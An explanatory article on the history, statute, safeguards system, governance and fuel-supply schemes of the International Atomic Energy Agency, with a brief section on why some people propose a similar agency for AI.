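# The IAEA's Dual Mandate: Promoting Nuclear Energy While Policing Its Misuse, and What It Suggests for an AI Agency

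## What are the IAEA's two jobs?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material for military purposes. The agency, based in Vienna, belongs to the United Nations system but has its own members, governing bodies and founding treaty. Eighty-one states approved that treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. US President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed such a body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953.

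News reports usually describe the Agency as the "nuclear watchdog" whose inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants. Many of its members know it better for its help in fields such as farming and medicine. When Angola won a seat on the Agency's governing board in September 2026, the country's ambassador praised its help with animal health, agriculture, water management and cancer treatment, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* report on the election.

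The IAEA's *History* describes a "dual mission – to promote and control the Atom" and traces it to Article II of the IAEA Statute. The first of the article's two sentences commits the Agency to "seek to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace ..." in all parts of the world. The second covers military use and is narrower than the word "watchdog" suggests. It requires the Agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses "assistance provided by it or at its request or under its supervision or control" to further a military purpose.

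So the founders told the Agency to police the help it gives. Article II does not cover a reactor that a state built alone, or bought from another state without the Agency's involvement. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and other checks by which the Agency verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III, which lists the Agency's functions, also lets it apply safeguards to a deal between states if the parties ask, and to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks, so a country does not become subject to inspection just by joining.

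When the Agency does supply a project, it has strong powers on paper. The recipient must promise not to use the assistance for any military purpose and must accept safeguards. Inspectors then have "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. If the recipient breaks the terms and does not fix the breach, the Agency may stop the assistance and take back what it supplied.

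### How the same plant can serve a reactor or a bomb

The two jobs need to be joined largely because civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. Both technologies use the same materials and much of the same machinery.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants do this by spinning uranium as a gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which slightly separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Uranium enriched to below 20 per cent counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), the usual reactor fuel. A plant that makes LEU can also make weapons material if its operators rearrange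 the chains or feed the product through again.

Making ordinary reactor fuel is most of the work of making bomb material. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose that a plant removes only uranium-238. To reach 4 per cent, it must remove 825 atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 163 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent only about 4. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the conclusion still holds. This is why diplomats argue over enrichment percentages. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, now defunct, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran held some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, as nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*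 (2026) reported.

Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. It hardly occurs in nature, but every uranium-fuelled reactor makes it, because some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. The plutonium is of little use to a bomb-maker while it stays inside the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. In reprocessing, operators cut up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. They can then make it into fresh reactor fuel or the core of a weapon. The IAEA treats just 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

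The Statute therefore classes plutonium-239 and enriched uranium as "special fissionable material", separate from natural uranium and thorium, which it calls "source material". It also gives the Agency the right to approve how recipients of its projects reprocess spent fuel, and to require them to deposit with it any surplus special fissionable material that might otherwise be stockpiled.

### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

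The earliest safeguards agreements were item-specific. Such an agreement names a reactor, a consignment of fuel or some other item, and inspectors check only what it names. The Agency's board approved ad hoc arrangements in 1959 and then wrote general rules, according to an IAEA history of the system. A tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit group, says these rules covered small reactors from 1961 and large ones from 1964. By 1968 they also covered reprocessing and fuel-fabrication plants. India, Israel and Pakistan still have item-specific agreements. The weakness of these agreements is that a government can open one reactor to inspectors and run another, unlisted, for its weapons programme.

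The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, made safeguards the general rule. The treaty divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of its nuclear capabilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

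Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so that others can verify that they are keeping this promise. It also forbids every party to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or using it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. Parties in a position to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due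 consideration for developing countries. Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and governments have disputed for decades whether the right extends to them.

The NPT thus gave the job of verification, but not promotion, to the IAEA by name. Article IV places the duty to cooperate on the parties, who may fulfil it directly or through international organisations, while the Agency's own duty to promote still rests on its Statute. In *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, the Carnegie Endowment analyst Hibbs (2017) argues that the status of safeguards as treaty obligations has strengthened states' resolve to pay for them and given the Agency's staff considerable autonomy in carrying them out. Technical cooperation has no such footing and depends more on bargaining between the members and the staff.

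The NPT's test is also looser than the Statute's in one respect. NPT safeguards exist to detect diversion to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, whereas the Statute rules out the use of Agency assistance for any military purpose. The NPT therefore permits a reactor that powers a military submarine, because it is not an explosive, but the IAEA may not help to build one.

A state meets its Article III duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements, and use tamper-proof seals and cameras between visits. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the aim as "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities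 of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. States with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends many routine procedures. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement that lets inspectors into selected civilian facilities.

This method relies on the state's own declaration, a weakness that became clear when Iraq was found to have run a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive agreement. After that discovery, and later problems in North Korea, the IAEA concluded that it must also look for undeclared material and activities, and that it lacked the legal authority for some of the necessary measures. In May 1997 its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement that gives inspectors more information and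 wider access. The protocol covers every part of a country's nuclear fuel cycle, "from mines to nuclear waste" in the words of the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework*. A state with a comprehensive agreement that adopts the protocol must accept all of its measures, while nuclear-weapon states and states outside the NPT may choose which measures to accept.

By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The protocol is voluntary, so inspectors have only the older, narrower powers in several dozen countries. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

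### Who runs the Agency and who pays for it

All members sit in the General Conference, which meets every year and gives each of them one vote, so developing countries hold a majority. The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and can discuss anything within the Statute, but on most matters of substance it can only make recommendations. The 35-member Board of Governors approves safeguards agreements, considers requests for projects and decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, at present 13, for one-year seats. They can keep these seats for as long as they stay advanced, which guarantees the nuclear suppliers places on the Board. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, with quotas for each region.

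The Director General heads a staff of about 2,500 (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, 2026). The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and the Director General works under the Board's control. Rafael Grossi of Argentina has held the post since December 2019, and in November 2026 he was also a candidate for UN secretary-general (Al Jazeera, *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job*, 2026).

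Different departments do the two jobs. The Department of Safeguards employs the inspectors. The Department of Technical Cooperation manages the Technical Cooperation (TC) programme, which provides members with training, equipment and expert advice, and relies on specialists from other departments for the science. Each department has its own deputy director general, but both answer to the same Director General, and the same Board oversees them.

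Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Under Article XII of the Statute, the Board may also cut off the assistance the state receives and call for the return of materials and equipment. This is the one penalty that links the Agency's two jobs, and the effect of threatening it depends on how much the state wants the assistance. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude that the Agency cannot take action directly and can only supply information to those who can. That is right about sanctions and force, which are matters for the Security Council and governments, but it leaves out the Board's power to withdraw assistance.

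The two jobs are largely funded from different sources. Safeguards are funded from the regular budget, which members must pay into on a scale that follows the United Nations' own. A member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Conference excuses it. Most of the TC programme is funded from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which members contribute voluntarily. The split matters because members want different things from the Agency. According to Hibbs, states with nuclear weapons or advanced nuclear industries see it mainly as a means of non-proliferation and security, while nearly all the rest see it as a means of development, and the TC programme is the main reason the great majority of members belong.

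The IAEA now has 182 members. The newest is Timor-Leste, whose application the General Conference approved in September 2026. North Korea joined in 1974 and left in 1994, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*. IAEA membership is separate from membership of the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan have belonged to the IAEA since 1957 but have never joined the treaty. Andorra and Bhutan are parties to the treaty and accept safeguards under it, but the IAEA (2026) still lists them as non-members.

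### Why people propose an "IAEA for AI"

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Training and running it take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter. The comparison with nuclear energy appeals to people because a model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone make a poison, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, and because the IAEA is the best-known international body that inspects a dangerous technology. Wasil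 and colleagues argue that the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy gives states a reason to take part, and that an AI agreement might attract members in the same way, by sharing safe applications of the technology.

Whether that would work depends in part on what happened in the nuclear case, including why the founders tied promotion to inspection, what members received for joining, and whether the help brought any government closer to a bomb. Critics have long suspected that an agency that promotes a technology will be lenient when inspecting it. Defenders reply that without the assistance, many poorer states would never have supported inspection at all. An AI agency would also face the technical question of how far anyone can share the benefits of a powerful model without handing over the capability that made inspection seem necessary.

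## Why was promotion written into the IAEA's Statute?

The first serious plan for controlling nuclear energy would also have promoted it, but the plan relied on international ownership instead of inspection. In March 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government that inspection would not be enough while national governments ran the dangerous plants. The committee proposed an international authority that would own or operate every activity that yields fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb. The authority would also license and inspect other nuclear activities and promote research and peaceful uses. Once it was working, the United States would destroy its nuclear weapons.

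The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators without a great-power veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days by proposing the reverse order: a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the destruction of all existing ones within three months, and only then talks about controls. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), Stalin had already ordered his own bomb programme and had no intention of giving it up. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and worked for the Agency until 1981, so he writes as an insider, though often a critical one.

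The Commission gave up in 1949. The US Congress had meanwhile tried secrecy through the McMahon Act of 1946, which forbade the exchange of information even on industrial uses until effective safeguards existed. The United States, Britain and Canada also bought up nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Neither measure worked for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

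### Eisenhower's pool of bomb material

By 1953 American officials thought it was too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of weapons, so a disarmament treaty that depended on full inspection looked hopeless. A panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer urged the government to tell the public frankly about the arms race. Eisenhower's speechwriter tried to write a speech that did this, but his drafts described little except atomic catastrophe. In September Eisenhower seems to have thought of the idea that became the hopeful half of the speech.

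Eisenhower presented his proposal to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The governments "principally involved" would each hand over part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would store and guard it and allocate it to peaceful uses such as power generation. Material given to the agency could not go into weapons, so if the United States and the Soviet Union gave enough, neither would keep the stock it needed for a surprise knock-out blow. According to Fischer in *Looking back*, this was to be the agency's chief purpose, and in time the agency would also monitor a freeze on making new fissile material.

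After the failure of 1946, the plan was very attractive because it could start without inspectors searching Soviet territory. The agency only had to count and protect the material it received. Promotion served a definite purpose in the original design because the bomb material was supposed to go to reactors and laboratories.

However, donations to the pool could shrink the arsenals only if they exceeded production, and the plan did not make either side stop producing. The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer calls the pool a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to cut their forces.

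The United States had commercial and diplomatic motives as well as disarmament. American companies feared losing reactor markets to the British and Canadians, and the government wanted to win support in the developing world. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to the "power-starved nations" of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Congress loosened the secrecy rules in 1954, and by the end of 1959 the United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

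American officials were also inconsistent about the disarmament purpose. In a May 1954 note, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the proposal "was not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". Yet in 1956 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was still telling delegates that the new agency would divert important amounts of material from bomb arsenals. Both statements appear in *Atoms for Peace*, by Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had worked on the American side of the negotiations.

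### The Soviet objection

The Soviet government saw a flaw in the plan at once. In a note of January 1954, it argued that peaceful nuclear work also produces material for bombs, so encouraging it worldwide could intensify the arms race. When Molotov made the point in person, Dulles was doubtful. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. The Soviets then asked how the United States planned to stop this material from spreading, and the best reply the Americans could give, in Smith's words, was that "ways could be found".

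The objection was technically correct, but it also served a Soviet bargaining position. Moscow wanted a complete ban on nuclear weapons before it would discuss anything else, and in the meantime it opposed any agency that handled large amounts of fissile material, with or without safeguards. Yet the Soviet Union exported reactors itself once the competition for friends began. It asked its customers to promise peaceful use and to return their used fuel, along with the plutonium in it, but it sent no inspectors.

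American officials worked out a fuller case for promotion as they prepared for talks on safeguards, despite their misgivings. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, describes promotion and control as contradictory aims and says that "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other." Officials considered mixing gamma-ray emitters into nuclear material so that inspectors could track it, but this proved impracticable. A task force estimated that a single moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should drop the policy of promotion altogether. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the field to suppliers who worried less about diversion. Nuclear technology would then still spread,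 but with fewer controls.

Bechhoefer and Stein set out the same reasoning as a choice of three courses. Governments could trade nuclear material without safeguards, but many states would soon be able to build bombs. They could hold back peaceful uses, which then seemed to mean holding back the world's supply of power. Or they could permit peaceful uses under safeguards "designed to deter" new weapons programmes, as the Statute does. The argument depends on two assumptions that nobody could test in 1956: that the technology would spread at much the same speed without American help, and that the safeguards would work. Ten years later, the British writer Leonard Beaton rejected the whole policy, saying that "only a social psychologist could hope to explain" why nuclear powers had spread the industry that makes the weapons in the belief that this would make the world safer.

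### From eight nations to eighty-two

With the Soviet Union holding out, the United States announced that it would go ahead anyway, but with a changed plan. In November 1954 its UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency might act as a "clearing-house", matching states that wanted nuclear material with states that could supply it, and never take custody of the material. The agency's purpose would then be to spread peaceful nuclear technology, with safeguards as a condition of supply. It would not reduce the superpowers' stocks.

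Britain supplied the first full draft of a statute in December 1954. The United States revised it, and early in 1955 the two began talks in Washington with France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. The last five were included because they produced uranium. Their draft, which the United States circulated in August 1955, already had the dual aim of promoting peaceful uses and preventing military ones. Promotion was thus in the text before any developing country joined the talks. The draft also settled that joining would legally oblige a state only to pay its share of the costs. Safeguards would apply only to states that asked for help.

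Two events that summer changed the talks. In July the Soviet Union agreed to join them and promised 50 kilograms of uranium-235 for the new agency. In August some 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its president, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. The United States and other governments competed to declassify their research. France even published the technique of reprocessing, until then a closely guarded secret.

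The group, enlarged to include the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The group kept the structure of the Western draft but altered the balance. The head of the Agency, until then called a "General Manager" as in a trading company, became a Director General as in other UN bodies. India devised the formula for the Board of Governors, which gave lasting seats to the most advanced nuclear states in the world and in each region. The United States replaced the vague safeguards of the first draft with detailed ones copied from its own bilateral agreements. India and the Soviet Union tried to weaken these. Most of their attempts failed, but India secured wording that limited the Agency's powers to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement".

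The final conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956, with 82 states taking part. Its rules favoured the Washington draft because any amendment needed a two-thirds majority. The conference adopted the text unanimously on 23 October, and 70 states signed it three days later. The Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from the five leading nuclear states, and it had 26 when it took effect in July 1957.

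The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich regards the IAEA as the first major international organisation that developing countries considerably influenced as it was being formed, according to the Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*. The article also describes American-Soviet understanding during the talks as strikingly good at times. The conference records mostly support her view. States outside the Washington group proposed most of the amendments, and about half of those that came to a vote passed. But these states could not change who ran the Agency. A proposal by Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria to give Africa and the Middle East more say on the Board failed on a 26–26 tie. The American and Soviet delegates had both urged the conference to leave the formula for the Board's membership alone.

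### India's case against the safeguards

Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates. Several developing countries likened them to neo-colonialism, and India, represented by Bhabha, led the opposition. The opponents objected that the Statute would treat states unequally. A state that built its own reactors and used its own uranium would face no inspection, even if it was making bombs, while a poor state that asked for help with a power station would have to let inspectors see its records and facilities.

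India applied this argument to several parts of the draft. It said that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries that had their own reserves and did not need to import any. India also had its own interest to defend, since it planned to run its CIRUS research reactor on natural uranium. Bhabha also objected that a country that started its programme with the Agency's help would never be free of inspectors, because safeguards would apply to every later generation of material. If the Agency supplied fuel, the plutonium made from that fuel would come under inspection, and so would whatever a reactor made from that plutonium.

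Bhabha's sharpest attack was on the draft Statute's provision giving the Agency an almost unrestricted right to dispose of the plutonium that countries receiving aid recovered from their used fuel. The Americans considered this right essential because a state with a stockpile of separated plutonium could quickly make weapons. Bhabha replied that it would let the Board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the recipient countries.

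An Indian delegate also pointed out that a state with a weapons programme could run its civilian reactors on the Agency's fuel and use its own uranium for bombs. Inspectors could not prevent this, because none of the Agency's fuel would be diverted. India therefore suggested denying all assistance to states with military programmes, but the conference did not adopt the idea.

Other delegations shared the complaint about inequality. The Soviet delegate said that safeguards would be meaningful if they came with a ban on atomic weapons and covered suppliers as well as recipients. Thailand's delegate, appealing to "equality and equity", proposed that any state should be able to request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Fischer suspects that the United States inspired the proposal. Some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected,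 and a late-night committee did not bother to write a rule for recovering the cost. The clause passed and later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

The French and Swiss delegations found the compromise on plutonium. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards, so India lost that point. In return, a state could keep the plutonium it recovered, under continuing safeguards, as long as it used it for research or in reactors it already had or was building. It would have to deposit any surplus with the Agency, but could get it back promptly when it needed it for one of these uses. Bechhoefer and Stein say this removed the last obstacle to unanimous approval. India's gain was more in principle than in the amount of plutonium states could keep. Bechhoefer and Stein observe that, with the technology of the day, states could use very little plutonium in these ways and would have to hand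 over most of it.

The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, a summary of Roehrlich's book of that name, reports her view that the dual mandate was pivotal to the Agency's legitimacy and acceptance. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, also titled *Inspectors for Peace*, reports that developing states suspected inspection was a great-power attempt to limit their access to nuclear technology. An agency that only inspected would have had little to offer them. But the unanimous vote for the Statute does not prove that the offer of help won them over. Joining required little and brought no inspection, so a government could approve the Statute, turn down the Agency's help and remain as free as before.

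### What the clauses say

Article III turns the two aims into functions. To promote nuclear energy, the Agency may assist research, development and practical uses, act as a go-between when one member wants to buy from another, provide materials and equipment, spread scientific information, and encourage the exchange and training of experts. Poland proposed the words on training. The Agency may also set safety standards and, if it cannot get what it needs on acceptable terms, build its own plants. The article mentions the needs of the "under-developed areas of the world" twice, once on supplying materials and once on dividing the Agency's resources. It does not mention technical assistance by name. The conference voted down specific schemes, including scholarships and a world university of the atom, on the ground that the Board should choose the activities later.

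Paragraph C of Article III forbids the Agency to attach "political, economic, military, or other conditions incompatible with the provisions of this Statute" to its assistance. The Agency can still set some conditions, since the Statute itself demands safeguards and a promise of peaceful use, but it cannot make a reactor depend on, say, a military alliance or a vote at the United Nations. A Board that also demanded inspection of all the country's other nuclear activities would be going beyond the Statute, which requires safeguards only on the assisted project. Paragraph C leaves unclear whether such a demand would be "incompatible" with the Statute or merely additional to it.

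Article XI of the IAEA Statute describes how a member gets help. The state explains what it wants and why, and the Agency may, with the state's approval, send its own staff or outside experts to examine the project. The Board then considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the state has the money and staff to run it safely, whether it could get the same help elsewhere, and whether the Agency's resources are being shared fairly. The list does not include the risk that the applicant wants a bomb, although the Board may weigh "such other matters as may be relevant". The founders dealt with that risk at the next step, the project agreement, where the Board cannot waive the peaceful-use promise or the safeguards.

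The founders expected such projects to be the normal form of assistance, and a Latin American amendment allowed the Agency to help members find outside finance for them. In practice, the Agency mostly provided training, experts and small equipment. Officials soon decided that this help did not count as "Agency projects", so it needed neither the Board's case-by-case evaluation nor safeguards. As a result, much of the Agency's promotional work was not subject to the controls in Articles XI and XII.

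Article XII sets out what the Agency may do once a project is under way. It may examine the design of a reactor or other plant, but only to check that it serves no military purpose, meets safety rules and can be inspected. It may also require operating records and reports. The Agency chooses its inspectors after consulting the state. The state's officials may accompany them, a right that Switzerland proposed, but must not cause delay. The inspectors must also check the Agency's own operations, so the founders foresaw that its promotional work might need oversight. The Agency may also take back misused material, but Bechhoefer and Stein point out that this would ultimately depend on the cooperation of the state that had misused it.

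Article XIV divides the Agency's costs into two categories. All members must pay for "administrative expenses", which cover most staff, meetings, the preparation of projects, the distribution of information and safeguards. The second category covers the materials, equipment and facilities that the Agency supplies. The founders expected the Agency to buy and sell these like a trading company, charging enough to cover its costs. Any surplus and voluntary gifts would go into a general fund, which the Board could spend with the General Conference's approval.

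This division suited the countries that expected to pay most. Western governments had worried that developing states would use their votes in the General Conference to expand technical aid, and Article XIV requires a two-thirds majority there on all financial questions. But the trading business hardly materialised, and voluntary gifts, which the founders had treated as a supplement, became the main source of money for technical assistance. Funding for safeguards is compulsory, and governments have argued over the imbalance ever since.

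## What became of the plan for a nuclear fuel bank?

Article IX of the IAEA Statute sets out how the Agency was to obtain the nuclear material it would trade in. Each new member had three months to tell the Agency how much uranium, plutonium or other material it was prepared to supply, and had to report again by 1 November every year. A member could offer as little as it liked, but once it made an offer, the Agency could require it to deliver the material "without delay" to another member, or to the Agency for use in its own facilities.

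Until then the member could store its fissile material at home or, if the Agency agreed, in the Agency's depots. The Agency had to protect whatever it held against bad weather, theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and to avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region. It was also supposed to set up laboratories to check the material it received, and housing for their staff. The Statute counts guards among the Agency's staff.

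The project agreement that Article XI requires would keep the material under safeguards after its transfer to the user. The agreement would also set the amount, the charges and the conditions of transfer, and the Agency would use the charges to reimburse the supplier.

The Board would decide how to use the material members contributed, and no member could insist that the Agency keep its contribution separate or send it to a particular project. This suited recipients, who would not owe their fuel to any one government, much better than it suited suppliers, who gave up control over where their material went.

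### Pledges that stayed at home

The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other members offered before July 1960. The Soviet Union kept its pledge at the 50 kilograms it had promised in 1955 and Britain pledged 20, so the promise to match added little. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Sri Lanka offered source material, according to Fischer's history. The IAEA now counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and by that measure the American pledge was enough for about 200 bombs.

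Hardly any of this material reached Vienna. Much later, the Agency's own laboratory received a few grams from the United States. Members that needed small samples for their laboratories applied to the Board, and the supplier shipped them directly to the members. The Agency built no depots and hired no guards. Fischer describes Article IX and the related payment clauses as "dead letters".

Three tons of natural uranium that Canada supplied to Japan mattered more for inspection than for supply, because they were the first material to which the Agency applied safeguards. The Western members of the Board secured those safeguards in 1959, despite resistance from the Soviet Union and from several developing countries led by India.

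The plan failed partly because there was little demand. Eisenhower had thought fissile material was scarce, but by 1957 there was a glut, and competitive nuclear power was much further off than he had imagined. Fischer concludes that the Agency's stores would have had few customers even if they had existed. Countries that wanted fuel or a reactor found it simpler, quicker and no more expensive to deal directly with the supplier.

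The suppliers had their own reasons to avoid the Agency. In a bilateral deal the US government could choose its partner, with congressional oversight, whereas the Agency would have had to consider any member, whatever its political system or alliances. The Agency also had no effective safeguards system at first. By the end of 1958 governments had signed 68 bilateral agreements on nuclear assistance, 45 of them with the United States, 12 with Britain, 9 with the Soviet Union and 2 with Canada. The Agency's first Director General, the former US congressman Sterling Cole, criticised his own country for undercutting one of the Agency's main intended functions. Washington did not change course, and in 1958 it also accepted the safeguards of Euratom, the nuclear community of six West European states, as a substitute for the IAEA's. This kept the Agency out of the most promising market for nuclear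 power.

That left the Agency an occasional role as a broker. Mexico and Yugoslavia obtained American-made power reactors through it, probably because they preferred not to buy directly from a superpower. Fischer calls the arrangement a "legal fiction". A 1968 deal with Pakistan came closer to what the founders had intended. The Agency supplied American enriched uranium for booster rods in the Kanupp power reactor, and the project agreement placed both the uranium and the reactor under safeguards, even though the Agency had played no part in supplying the reactor or its first fuel. A modest supply could therefore still lead to a good deal of inspection, but few states had a reason to ask the Agency for supplies.

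### The search for assured supply

The idea of guaranteeing supplies returned in the 1970s, when importers had new reasons to doubt the exporters' reliability. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting governments then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1977 guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in practice authorised exports of both stopped.

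The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further, requiring most non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material before they could buy from the United States. It also called for the renegotiation of almost every existing American cooperation agreement. A country with an existing contract could therefore lose its fuel unless it accepted new terms. Several importers saw the law as a threat to break agreements. Even Switzerland, which was under little suspicion, had difficulty getting American consent to reprocess its spent fuel.

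President Jimmy Carter hoped to use a technical study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, to persuade other governments that the "once-through" fuel cycle was less likely to spread weapons than reprocessing. In a once-through cycle, operators treat spent fuel as waste and never separate the plutonium. The study opened in Washington in October 1977 and ended in Vienna in February 1980, after 133 meetings in which 66 countries took some part. The IAEA provided support, but the project was American.

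The study declined to rank the fuel cycles. It concluded that a decision to acquire nuclear weapons is essentially political and does not depend on the choice of fuel cycle. Fischer considers this sensible, but he points out that reprocessing yields material usable in weapons, while the once-through cycle does not. News that a Pakistani scientist had taken home the plans of a Dutch centrifuge plant also weakened Carter's case, because it suggested that enrichment might be the more attractive route to a bomb. Many of the study's forecasts soon proved wrong. It had expected nuclear power to grow fast and uranium to become scarce and expensive.

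It did recommend three kinds of international cooperation. The first was to store separated plutonium under international control, but governments never agreed on a system. Depositing plutonium would have made countries depend on an international body in much the same way that Bhabha had attacked in 1956. The main plutonium-holding countries later settled for publishing figures on their stocks. The second recommendation, shared storage of spent fuel, failed because no country showed interest in storing other countries' fuel.

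The third was a long-term assurance of supply, tied to safeguards. The Board of Governors created a Committee on Assurances of Supply, which began discussions in June 1980. The main exporters wanted safeguards on at least everything they sold and any nuclear material made with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries insisted on safeguards over all the buyer's nuclear activities. Importers outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and some would have been content with no safeguards at all. Even buyers inside the treaty still resented the 1978 law.

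The Committee achieved very little, and it is hard to see how it could have achieved more. Importers' greatest fear was that exporters would change the conditions of supply after a deal was signed, but exporters regarded their freedom to set conditions as their main tool against proliferation. A 1987 UN conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation also achieved little. By 1995 the problem had largely faded anyway, because nuclear energy was a buyers' market and most countries could easily get fuel if they accepted comprehensive safeguards.

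### The bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) revived the idea on a smaller scale by offering money for a reserve of low-enriched uranium under the IAEA. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan also contributed. The donations totaled 150 million US dollars, which the IAEA expected to cover setting up the reserve and its first ten years of operation. All the contributions were voluntary, so members did not have to pay for the bank through the IAEA's regular budget.

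The Board decided to create the IAEA LEU Bank in 2010. Kazakhstan agreed in August 2015 to host it, and the bank opened two years later, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. The uranium arrived in two shipments in 2019, the second from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company. Cornel Feruta, then the IAEA's acting head, said the Agency had never undertaken a project of such "legal, operational and logistical complexity", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

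The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the chemical form that enrichment plants use, in sixty steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. This is enough for about one full core of a 1,000-megawatt pressurised water reactor. The IAEA says it could power a large city for three years. About two-thirds of the weight is uranium. If 4 to 5 per cent of that uranium is uranium-235, the bank contains roughly 2.4 to 3 tonnes of the isotope, less than the United States alone pledged in the 1950s.

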